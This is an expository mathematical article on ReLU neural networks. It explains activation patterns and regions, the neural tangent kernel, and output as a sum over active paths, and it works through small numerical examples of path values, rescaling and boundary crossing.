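# Separating gates from values in ReLU networks: active paths, the neural path kernel and what learned gates carry

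## ReLU units, activation patterns and the affine map of a region

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common building blocks of artificial neural networks, outputs its input unchanged if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This rule can be read as two operations. The gate is a switch that is either on or off, and the value is the arithmetic that the weights perform once the gates are given. Normally the same weights control both. Since about 2019, researchers have separated the two, first on paper and then in working networks, to find out what each contributes. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, concluded from experiments on two small image datasets that almost everything a ReLU network learns is in its gates.

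### One unit, two jobs

A feedforward network turns an input vector $x$ into an output by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Training adjusts both. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU to each coordinate. For a network with $L$ weight matrices, and so $L-1$ hidden layers:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad z_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \max(0, z_l) \quad (l = 1,\dots,L-1), \qquad f(x) = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L.$$

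The entries of $z_l$ are the pre-activations of layer $l$. Each hidden unit corresponds to one row of $W_l$ and one entry of $b_l$. To simplify notation, we treat $f(x)$ as a single number. A ten-class classifier has ten such outputs, all computed from the same hidden units.

The ReLU is a product:

$$\max(0, z) = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot z,$$

where the first factor, the gate, equals 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 if not. Take a unit with weights $(2,-1)$ and no bias. The input $(3,1)$ gives a pre-activation of 5, the gate is 1, and 5 comes out. The input $(1,4)$ gives $-2$, the gate is 0, and nothing comes out.

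A ReLU unit's gate and value depend on the same weight vector. Multiplying the unit's weights and bias by ten makes its output ten times larger without changing the gate on any input, so the overall scale can change the value alone. Changing the weight vector's direction, however, changes both the value and the set of inputs that open the gate. In *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) assume that this coupling has no strong theoretical justification. In their view, it is justified mostly by how well ReLU networks work in practice, and they study units with separate vectors for the gate and the value.

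### Patterns and regions

An input's activation pattern is a string of zeros and ones that gives the gate of every hidden unit for that input. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, no biases, and these weights:

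$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Feed in $(1,2)$. The first layer's pre-activations are $1, 2, -2$, so its gates are 110 and it passes on $(1,2,0)$. The second layer's pre-activations are $1, 2, 0$, its gates are again 110, and the output is $1 - 2 + 0 = -1$. Repeating this over the whole plane turns up seven patterns:

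| Gates (layer 1, layer 2) | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 010, 110 | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | $0$ |
| 000, 000 | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 = 0$ | $0$ |
| 001, 001 | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $-x_2$ |
| 101, 001 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $-x_2$ |
| 100, 000 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 = 0$ | $0$ |
| 110, 010 | $x_1 > 0,\ 0 < x_2 \le x_1$ | $-x_2$ |
| 110, 110 | $x_2 > x_1 > 0$ | $-x_1$ |

Two of the seven regions are half-lines, which exist because a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as off. Some papers count it as on. The unit's output is zero either way, so the choice only affects how points on the borders are assigned to regions.

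The regions are always convex because each is an intersection of half-spaces. A first-layer gate is on exactly when $w\cdot x + b > 0$, which picks out one side of a flat boundary. Once all the first-layer gates are fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of $x$, so the second-layer gates also have flat boundaries within that piece of the input space. The same holds for every later layer. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that, across the whole input space, the boundary of a deeper unit can bend, but only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

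Six gates allow 64 patterns, but this network realises only seven. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) built another toy network with two inputs and six hidden units, this time with biases, and got 22 regions. For larger networks, the count depends heavily on whether one considers the full input space or a slice of it. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions grows no faster than roughly the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, with no exponential growth in depth. When they counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the space of MNIST images (handwritten digits), they found about half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for three layers of twenty, and training changed this count little. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in the full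 space their bound for a network that small is just $2^{60}$, the number of conceivable patterns. With so many possible patterns, regions can be tiny. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) give one reason not to explain a network region by region, which is that a trained network may assign nearly every example its own pattern.

The term "linear region" is common but ambiguous, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use. Two of them depend on the gates, and so on the particular network, because two networks can compute the same function and still divide the input space into different activation regions. The other four depend only on the function the network computes. In the example above, the gate-based counts give seven regions, or five without the half-lines, while three of the four function-based counts give three.

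### Multiplying out the layers

Within a region the gates are constants, and this makes the whole network collapse. Put the gates of layer $l$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D_l$, with zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $D_l$ keeps the coordinates whose gates are on and erases the rest, so a hidden layer becomes

$$h_l = D_l\,(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l).$$

No maximum remains in the formula. For a network with two hidden layers, substitute the first layer into the second and the second into the output:

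$$f(x) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x \;+\; W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 \;+\; W_3 D_2 b_2 \;+\; b_3.$$

The general case follows the same scheme:

$$f(x) = A x + c, \qquad A = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1, \qquad c = b_L + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots W_{k+1} D_k\, b_k.$$

This is the collapsed affine map of the region ("affine" means linear plus a constant). Each bias is added at its own layer, then multiplied by that layer's gates and by the weights and gates of the layers after it. In the region 110, 110 of the example, a bias of 0.5 on the first unit of the first layer would add $-0.5$ to the output. In the region 010, 110, that unit is off and its bias contributes nothing. As Sudjianto and colleagues point out, if every gate in some layer is off, the matrix $A$ is zero and the output is constant across the region. Only the biases of later layers then determine the output.

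For the region 110, 110, the matrix product is $(-1, 0)$, which gives the $-x_1$ in the table. The collapsed map equals the network exactly at every point of its region, however large the region is, unlike a tangent line to a curve, which is accurate only near one point.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used this kind of rewriting to turn a trained network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers, and Sudjianto and colleagues built a software toolkit on it. Cheng and colleagues observe that the changing masks $D_l$ are the only source of nonlinearity in the network. This is true with respect to the input, but the masks also depend on the weights. The network computes $D_1$ from $W_1$ and $b_1$, and $D_2$ from everything up to the second layer, so $W_1$ appears in the formula as a factor and also affects every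 mask.

A small change in the weights changes the values immediately, but it changes the gates only if some pre-activation crosses zero. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) prove in *Regime Change Hypothesis* that for almost all weights and almost all inputs, a small enough change leaves the input's activation pattern unchanged.

### Kernels, and the one that describes training

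Much of the theory about gates uses kernels. A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that returns a number for two inputs, usually larger the more alike they are. The ordinary dot product $x\cdot x'$ is a kernel. Any other kernel is a dot product of feature vectors computed from the inputs, and the choice of features determines which inputs count as similar.

To get a predictor out of a kernel, score the new input against every training example and add up the scores with suitable weights:

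$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i).$$

Suppose two training examples, labelled $1$ and $-1$, each score 1 against themselves and 0.5 against each other. The weights that reproduce both labels are $2$ and $-2$. A new input that scores 0.9 against the first example and 0.6 against the second then gets the prediction $1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6$, which has the same sign as the label of the example it resembles more. With $n$ examples, we collect their mutual scores in an $n \times n$ matrix $H$ and solve $H\alpha = y$ for the weights $\alpha$, where $y$ lists the labels. This is the simplest form of kernel regression, and its predictions depend on the inputs only through the scores.

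In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that gradient descent, the standard training method, has a kernel of its own. As the feature vector of an input, take the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights and biases, written together as $\theta$. This gradient lists how much the output at $x$ would move if one nudged each parameter. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients:

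$$K(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\ \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to an infinitesimal parameter update. When the value is large and positive, a step that raises the output at one input also raises it at the other. When the value is zero, a step taken to correct the error at one input does not change the output at the other, to first order.

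The training equation takes two lines to derive. Let $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on example $i$, and let gradient descent with very small steps minimise half the sum of squared errors. The parameters then move at the rate $-\sum_j e_j \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$. By the chain rule the output at $x_i$ moves at the inner product of $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ with that rate, which is $-\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,e_j$. In matrix form:

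$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K e.$$

So the error on each example shrinks or grows according to the errors on all the others, weighted by similarity.

Gates appear in this kernel as soon as one writes it out. Take one hidden layer without biases, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, g_j(x)\, w_j\cdot x$, where $g_j(x)$ is the gate of unit $j$ and $a_j$ its output weight. Since tiny changes of the weights leave the gates alone, differentiation treats $g_j(x)$ as a constant, and the kernel comes to

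$$K(x,x') = \sum_j g_j(x)\, g_j(x') \left[ a_j^2\, (x\cdot x') + (w_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x') \right].$$

A unit contributes to the comparison of two inputs only if its gate is on for both. In deeper networks, paths from input to output take the place of single units, and the neural path kernel of Lakshminarayanan and Singh compares inputs by the paths that are active for both.

The equation $de/dt = -Ke$ holds for any network, but $K$ depends on the current weights and so changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that $K$ keeps its initial value in the limit of infinitely wide layers, assuming a smoother nonlinearity than the ReLU. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) then proved that a fully trained ReLU network of large but finite width makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with the fixed kernel. They also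 computed the kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. This kernel classified 77% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, about five to six points below ordinary finite networks of the same design.

If a network's kernel never changes, the way it compares inputs is fixed before training uses any labels. Most practical networks don't have a fixed kernel. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that they often operate far from the infinite-width limit and adapt their internal representations as they train, and *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) also places realistic models outside the fixed-kernel regime. If the comparison between inputs changes during training, the gates could plausibly account for part of the change.

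### Why not stop at the affine map?

For a given network and input, the one-line collapsed map $Ax + c$ gives the exact output, and the exact response to any change of input that stays inside the region. For computing these outputs, the separate $D$'s and $W$'s seem unnecessary once they have been multiplied out.

In the small example, three of the seven regions have the same map, $-x_2$. In the region 001, 001, the signal runs through the third unit of each layer. In the region 110, 010, both of those units are off, and the signal runs through the second unit of each layer. $A$ and $c$ alone don't distinguish these two regions. The difference may only be an accident of how the network is wired, or keeping the gates and weights separate may reveal something about how a network relates one input to another and what it has learned.

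## The output as a sum over active paths

Matrix multiplication sums products of individual weights, and the collapsed map $Ax + c$ keeps only these sums. If we write the products separately, the same output is a sum with one term for each path, where a path runs from an input coordinate through one unit in each hidden layer to the output.

### Expanding the product

Without biases, the formula for the collapsed map reduces to

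$$f(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\, x.$$

Take two hidden layers first. Let $W_l(j,i)$ be the weight that leads from unit $i$ of layer $l-1$ to unit $j$ of layer $l$, and let $g_l(j)$ be the gate of unit $j$ in layer $l$ at the input $x$. Writing out the matrix product entry by entry gives

$$f(x) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} W_3(1,k)\, g_2(k)\, W_2(k,j)\, g_1(j)\, W_1(j,i)\, x_i .$$

The matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal, so they contribute one gate per unit and no further sums. Each choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$ picks out one path, which starts at input coordinate $i$ and runs through unit $j$ of the first hidden layer and unit $k$ of the second. The factors are now ordinary numbers, and unlike matrices they can change places:

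$$f(x) = \sum_{(i,j,k)} x_i \cdot \big[g_1(j)\, g_2(k)\big] \cdot \big[W_1(j,i)\, W_2(k,j)\, W_3(1,k)\big].$$

Each additional layer adds one index, one gate and one weight. In *GLAI*, Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025) prove the general case along these lines. They establish the gated matrix product by induction over the layers, then expand it. Because the gates in the formula are those of $x$, the formula holds for every input, not just those in one region.

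Lakshminarayanan and Singh gave names to the pieces. For a path $p$ that starts at input coordinate $s(p)$:

- The activity $\operatorname{act}_p(x)$ is the product of the gates along the path. It equals 1 if all of them are on, which makes the path active, and 0 otherwise.
- The neural path feature $\phi(x)$ is a vector with one entry per path, $\phi_p(x) = x_{s(p)}\operatorname{act}_p(x)$.
- The neural path value $v$ is a vector with one entry per path, where $v_p$ is the product of the weights along the path.

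The output is their inner product:

$$f(x) = \langle \phi(x), v\rangle = \sum_p x_{s(p)}\,\operatorname{act}_p(x)\, v_p .$$

The vector $v$ is the same for every input, and the weights affect $\phi(x)$ only by switching gates. Once the gates are known, the output is therefore linear in the path values. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) call this property linearity in the path space in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*. The output is not linear in the weights, because each path value is a product of several weights.

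The $i$-th entry of the collapsed map $A$ is the sum of the values of all active paths that start at coordinate $i$.

### A network with eight paths

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and no biases. Writing $u^+$ for $\max(0,u)$, its pre-activations and output are

$$a_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad a_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad b_1 = a_1^+ + a_2^+, \quad b_2 = a_1^+ - 2a_2^+, \quad f = b_1^+ - b_2^+ .$$

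There are eight paths, four from each input coordinate. The path from $x_2$ through $a_2$ and $b_2$ crosses the weights $-1$, $-2$ and $-1$, so its value is $-2$. The full list is:

| Path starts at | through $a_1, b_1$ | through $a_1, b_2$ | through $a_2, b_1$ | through $a_2, b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| $x_2$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-2$ |

Only hidden units have gates, so paths that run through the same hidden units are active for the same inputs, wherever they start. The next table therefore lists active paths by their hidden units, and each entry stands for two paths.

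| Input | $a_1, a_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ | Gates | Active paths run through | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (2,1)$ | $3, 1$ | $4, 1$ | 11, 11 | $a_1b_1$, $a_1b_2$, $a_2b_1$, $a_2b_2$ | $3$ |
| $B = (4,1)$ | $5, 3$ | $8, -1$ | 11, 10 | $a_1b_1$, $a_2b_1$ | $8$ |
| $C = (1,2)$ | $3, -1$ | $3, 3$ | 10, 11 | $a_1b_1$, $a_1b_2$ | $0$ |
| $D = (-2,1)$ | $-1, -3$ | $0, 0$ | 00, 00 | none | $0$ |

For $B$, with the paths in the order of the first table, the feature and value vectors are

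$$\phi(B) = (4, 0, 4, 0,\; 1, 0, 1, 0), \qquad v = (1, -1, 1, 2,\; 1, -1, -1, -2),$$

and their inner product is $4 + 4 + 1 - 1 = 8$. For $A$ all eight paths count, and the sum is $2\cdot(1-1+1+2) + 1\cdot(1-1-1-2) = 6 - 3 = 3$. $C$ and $D$ have the same output for different reasons: the contributions of $C$'s four active paths cancel, while $D$ has no active path at all.

### Counting paths and computing the sum

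In a fully connected network with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, $w$ units in every hidden layer and depth $d$ (the number of weight matrices, $L$ in the formulas above), a path chooses one starting coordinate and then one of $w$ units in each of $d-1$ hidden layers. The number of paths is

$$P = d_{\text{in}}\, w^{\,d-1}.$$

The small network has $2 \cdot 2^2 = 8$ paths. A network for MNIST images with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units has 784 million paths, although it has fewer than 100,000 weights. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) puts the number of paths at around $10^{53}$ for ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with about 12 million parameters.

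There are too many terms to add up one at a time, but an ordinary forward pass gets the same total because paths share segments. All paths through $b_1$ end with the same weight, so the network can add up what arrives at $b_1$ and then multiply by that weight once. At input $A$, four partial paths reach $b_1$ and contribute 2, 2, 1 and $-1$, which sum to 4, the pre-activation of $b_1$ in the table. Every unit adds up its incoming paths this way, so the whole computation takes one multiplication per weight.

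Counting active paths takes just as little computation. In a fully connected network, the number of active paths from any one input coordinate is the product of the numbers of open gates in each hidden layer. That gives $2\cdot 2 = 4$ for $A$, $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ for $B$, $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ for $C$ and 0 for $D$. The same method later gives the overlap of two inputs.

### Biases, skip connections, pooling and convolutions

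Practical networks are rarely plain stacks of fully connected layers. Rémi Gribonval, Pierre Stock, Antoine Gonon and others have extended the path sum to most of the usual components, under the name path-lifting. The path-lifting $\Phi(\theta)$ of a network with parameters $\theta$ is its vector of path values, and a separate matrix of zeros and ones records which paths are active. The most general version, in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023), applies to any network of ReLU, linear and pooling units whose connections contain no loops.

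A bias adds paths that start at its hidden unit instead of at an input. The value of each path is the bias times the weights along the path from that unit onwards, and it is multiplied by the constant 1 instead of an input coordinate. In the example, giving $a_2$ a bias of 0.2 would add two paths, one through $b_1$ with value $0.2$ and one through $b_2$ with value $0.2\cdot(-2)\cdot(-1) = 0.4$. At input $A$ both are active and no gate changes, so the output rises from 3 to 3.6. Mestre and colleagues reach the same result by appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to the input and passing it through each layer.

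Skip connections, which jump over one or more layers, make some paths shorter than others. A path has no gates in the layers it skips. If the example had a direct connection from $x_1$ to the output with weight 0.5, that path would be active for every input, and the output at $D$ would be $-1$ instead of 0.

Image networks also shrink their layers by pooling. Average pooling replaces a patch of $n$ units with their mean, so a path through it gains a factor of $1/n$ and no gate. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in the patch. Gonon and colleagues put gates on the connections into the max-pooling unit, so that the connection from the unit with the largest value is on and the others are off. If several units tie, only the connection from the first in a fixed order is on, since otherwise the sum would count the same value more than once.

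A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position of an image. It is equivalent to a fully connected layer whose large matrix is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights, so the same formula applies. Many paths then have the same value, because a path shifted by one pixel crosses the same weights at new positions. The shifted path has its own gates, so it can be off when the original is on. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, is an ordinary affine layer after training. Attention, the central component of language models, is the main standard part this framework leaves out.

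### Path sums before the separation of gates and values

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths of input, activity and weights. They wanted to connect the network's training loss with the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of disordered magnets that mathematicians know a lot about. To do this, they had to assume that each path is active at random, with the same probability for every path and independently of the input. They also had to assume that the inputs to different paths are independent of each other. Real networks violate both assumptions. In the example above, closing the gate of $a_1$ turns off four of the eight paths, and whether it closes depends on $x$. Under the first assumption, the gates carry no information about the input, so the analysis could not show what gates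 contribute. Balduzzi and colleagues also used sums over active paths in those years, to study the convergence of training in ReLU networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) measure the size of a network by its path norm, which depends on the path values but not the gates. In its simplest version, the path norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, which is 10 in the example. We can compute it in one forward pass by replacing every weight with its absolute value and feeding in the all-ones vector. The first layer then gives 2 and 2, the second gives 4 and 6, and the output is 10. The path norm also limits the network's sensitivity, since changing each input coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $10\varepsilon$. The true worst case in the example is $6\varepsilon$, in the region where all gates are on.

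For large networks the margin is enormous. Gonon and colleagues computed the path norm of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million labelled photographs, and got about $10^{30}$. They also proved an upper bound on the gap between test and training error that is proportional to the path norm, but it would have been informative only for a norm of about 10 or less. Pruning most of the network's weights reduced the norm to about $10^{17}$. They attribute the excess partly to the bound's worst-case assumption that every input activates every path. The norm also ignores signs, so paths whose contributions cancel count in full.

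### Rescaling changes the weights but not the paths

Neyshabur and colleagues had a practical reason for working with path values. Many different sets of weights give the same ReLU network, and all the sets that differ only by rescaling have the same path values. To rescale a unit, multiply its incoming weights and its bias by some $c > 0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. For $a_2$ in the example with $c = 10$, this gives

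$$a_2 = 10x_1 - 10x_2, \qquad b_1 = a_1^+ + 0.1\,a_2^+, \qquad b_2 = a_1^+ - 0.2\,a_2^+ .$$

The larger incoming weights don't change the gate of $a_2$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ receive the same numbers as before, so their gates don't change either. Any path through $a_2$ uses exactly one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors 10 and 1/10 cancel. The path from $x_1$ through $a_2$ and $b_2$ still has the value $10\cdot(-0.2)\cdot(-1) = 2$. A negative $c$ would not work, because it would flip the gate.

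Gradient descent is sensitive to rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how Path-SGD, the training method of Neyshabur and colleagues, avoids this. At each step, it penalises the change in the path values rather than the change in the weights, as ordinary gradient descent does. Large weights then receive proportionally larger updates, and rescaling a unit beforehand does not change the resulting function.

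Path values can also help decide which weights to remove from a network. The usual method removes the smallest weights. In the rescaled example, it would first remove the weights of 0.1 and 0.2 that leave $a_2$, although the second was the largest weight in the network before rescaling. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, instead score each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all paths that use it. The weight from $a_2$ to $b_2$ scores 4 both before and after rescaling. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, removing between 10% and 80% of the weights by this score and then retraining gave the same accuracy as the usual method. Randomly rescaling the original network changed which weights the usual method removed and sharply reduced the resulting accuracy, but it did not change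 which weights were removed by path score.

Behind the score is an inequality for two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in which no weight has opposite signs:

$$|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)| \;\le\; \max(1, \max_i |x_i|)\; \sum_p |\Phi_p(\theta) - \Phi_p(\theta')| .$$

The inequality holds even if many gates differ between the two networks. The proof uses a curve from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, divided into stretches on which all gates at $x$ are constant. On each stretch the output is linear in the path values, which bounds its change. The curve is chosen so that these changes add up to at most the right-hand side.

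The condition on signs is necessary because path values alone do not determine the gates. A single unit $u\max(0, vx)$ has one path, with value $uv$. This value is 1 both when $u = v = 1$, where the unit is on for positive $x$, and when $u = v = -1$, where it is on for negative $x$. Gonon and colleagues note in their earlier paper that the path values and the signs of the weights together determine the function.

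### Training in terms of path values

Path values cannot all vary independently. In the example, the four paths through $a_1$ have the values 1 and $-1$ from $x_1$, and 1 and $-1$ from $x_2$. Whatever the weights are, the first value times the fourth equals the second times the third, because both products contain the same weights. The same holds for the four paths through $a_2$, so only six of the eight values are free. Counting weights also gives six, since there are ten weights and each of the four hidden units can be rescaled without changing the path values.

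In general, the number of independent directions in which the path values can move equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, for almost all weights. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) proved this in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, and Verbockhaven (2026) gave a more elementary proof, by induction over the hidden units, in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*. Her proof uses the fact that the derivative of a path's value with respect to a weight is the value divided by the weight if the path uses that weight, and zero otherwise. A table of which paths use which weights therefore gives all the derivatives without backpropagation, the standard layer-by-layer method of computing gradients.

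Marcotte and colleagues asked whether one can describe training by the path values alone, without following the weights. The single unit $u\max(0,vx)$ shows what is missing. Suppose its gate is on for all training inputs, so that the loss depends only on $s = uv$, and call the loss $\ell(s)$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $u$ at the rate $-v\,\ell'(s)$ and $v$ at the rate $-u\,\ell'(s)$. The path value then changes at the rate

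$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -(u^2 + v^2)\,\ell'(s).$$

With $u = v = 1$, the factor in front is 2. With $u = 0.1$ and $v = 10$, the unit computes the same function and $s$ is still 1, but the factor is about 100, so training begins about fifty times as fast. The path value alone therefore doesn't determine the speed. The two rates imply that $\lambda = u^2 - v^2$ stays constant during training, and $u^2 + v^2 = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4s^2}$. So if we know $\lambda$ at the start, we can predict the whole course of $s$ without tracking $u$ and $v$.

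Larger networks have one such constant for every hidden unit, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, near almost any set of weights in a network of any depth, the path values and these constants together determine the weights, so the constants resolve the ambiguity left by rescaling. As long as no gate changes on the training data, the path values therefore follow their own equation, in which the starting weights appear only through the constants. This result assumes training with infinitely small steps, and the constants can drift when the steps are of ordinary size.

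Lebeurrier and colleagues use the freedom to rescale in PathCond, a method for faster training. They generalise the number $u^2+v^2$ to a matrix called the path kernel, which has one row and one column per path. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of two path values. The path kernel compares paths with each other, unlike the neural path kernel, which compares inputs. If the path kernel were the identity, ordinary training of the weights would move the path values just as if gradient descent acted directly on those values. PathCond rescales the hidden units once, before training, to bring the matrix as close as it can to a multiple of the identity. With $10^{53}$ paths, the matrix is too large to write down, so PathCond uses a smaller matrix with one row per parameter and the same nonzero eigenvalues, of which it needs only the diagonal.

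On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the training data) after this rescaling. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. A convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy, against 77% without rescaling. The rescaling took about as long as one epoch or less. These gains came at a small learning rate and faded at larger ones. Before training starts, the rescaled network has the same gates, path values and outputs as the original, so the difference must come from how training changes them.

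## What is lost when active paths are summed into one affine map

In the eight-path network, the collapsed map has no offset and two entries. Each entry is the sum of the active path values from one input coordinate. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, prove the same rule for any depth and any number of outputs. For each of the four inputs, the table splits the map by the hidden units that the paths run through. Each pair lists the path value from $x_1$, followed by the one from $x_2$.

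| Input | $a_1b_1$ | $a_1b_2$ | $a_2b_1$ | $a_2b_2$ | Map | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (2,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(-1,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(2,-2)$ | $(3,-3)$ | $3$ |
| $B = (4,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | off | $(1,-1)$ | off | $(2,0)$ | $8$ |
| $C = (1,2)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(-1,-1)$ | off | off | $(0,0)$ | $0$ |
| $D = (-2,1)$ | off | off | off | off | $(0,0)$ | $0$ |

Inside a region, the affine map predicts the network's output exactly, so knowing the separate paths can't improve the prediction. Knowing the paths helps when the weights change or the input leaves the region.

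### Cancellation

At $A$, the paths through $a_1$ contribute $(1,1)$ via $b_1$ and $(-1,-1)$ via $b_2$, and these cancel. The whole map $(3,-3)$ therefore comes from the paths through $a_2$, even though $a_1$ is on and has the larger activation (3, versus 1 for $a_2$). We couldn't tell from the map alone whether $a_1$ was on or off.

But deleting $a_1$ still changes the output at $A$. The pre-activation of $b_2$ falls from 1 to $-2$, the gate of $b_2$ closes, and the output drops from 3 to 1. If we delete $a_1$ but hold the other gates fixed, the output stays at 3. So the paths through $a_1$ add nothing to the output at $A$, but $a_1$ keeps the gate of $b_2$ open for the paths through $a_2$.

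The path sum also doesn't show why $b_2$ is on, because it takes the gates as given. We can find out by expanding the pre-activation of $b_2$ in the same way as the output. At $A$, the partial paths through $a_1$ contribute 3 and those through $a_2$ contribute $-2$, so $a_1$ keeps the gate open, by a margin of 1. However, this expansion takes the first-layer gates as given. In a deep network, we would have to repeat it for every gate of interest and then for the gates in the layers before it.

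Because the paths at $C$ cancel, it has the same map as $D$, where no path is active. The output is 0 near both points, but they differ in training. At $D$ the gradient of the output with respect to every weight is zero, so an example there with the wrong output contributes nothing to the gradient descent update. At $C$ four of the ten weights have nonzero gradients: 3 for each of the two output weights, 3 for the weight from $a_1$ to $b_1$, and $-3$ for the weight from $a_1$ to $b_2$. The neural tangent kernel of $C$ with itself is the sum of their squares, 36, while that of $D$ with any input is 0.

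### Changing a weight

Suppose we change the output weight of $b_2$ from $-1$ to $-0.5$. No gate depends on this weight, so the active paths stay the same for every input, but the values of the four paths through $b_2$ halve.

| Input | Map before | Map after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $(3,-3)$ | $(2.5,-1.5)$ | $3$ | $3.5$ |
| $B$ | $(2,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | $8$ | $8$ |
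| $C$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ | $0$ | $1.5$ |
| $D$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $0$ | $0$ |

$C$ and $D$ had identical maps before the change, but the change affects only $C$. You can't predict this from the two maps, because they don't record how much came through $b_2$. Someone who still has the weights could recompute the maps. Multiplying the factors $W_l$ and $D_l$ together loses the information, but the separate factors still contain everything that the list of paths does.

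The effect of changing a weight in an earlier layer is harder to predict because the change can also affect gates. Suppose we restore the output weight and instead raise the weight connecting $a_2$ to $b_2$ from $-2$ to $-1$. With the old gates, the path sum gives an output that falls from 3 to 2 at $A$ and stays at 8 at $B$, where the paths through $b_2$ are off. The result for $A$ is correct. At $B$, however, the pre-activation of $b_2$ rises from $-1$ to 2, so its gate opens and the output falls to 6. To predict the effect of such a change, we need to check the pre-activations as well as the active paths.

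### Crossing a boundary

On the straight line from $A$ to $B$, $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ rises from 2 to 4. Only the gate of $b_2$ changes on the way. With both first-layer gates on, the pre-activation of $b_2$ is

$$(x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = -x_1 + 3x_2,$$

which reaches zero at $(3,1)$. Since $b_2$ has the output weight $-1$, it contributes $(1,-3)$ to the map while it is on. When its gate closes, this contribution disappears, so the map changes by $(-1,3)$, from $(3,-3)$ to $(2,0)$.

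The output is continuous across the boundary. At $(3,1)$ both maps give 6, because a unit with a pre-activation of zero contributes nothing whether its gate is on or off. The maps differ more as we move away from the boundary. Applying the map of $A$ at $B$ gives 9 instead of 8. The error of 1 is the pre-activation of $b_2$ at $B$, which is $-1$, times its output weight of $-1$.

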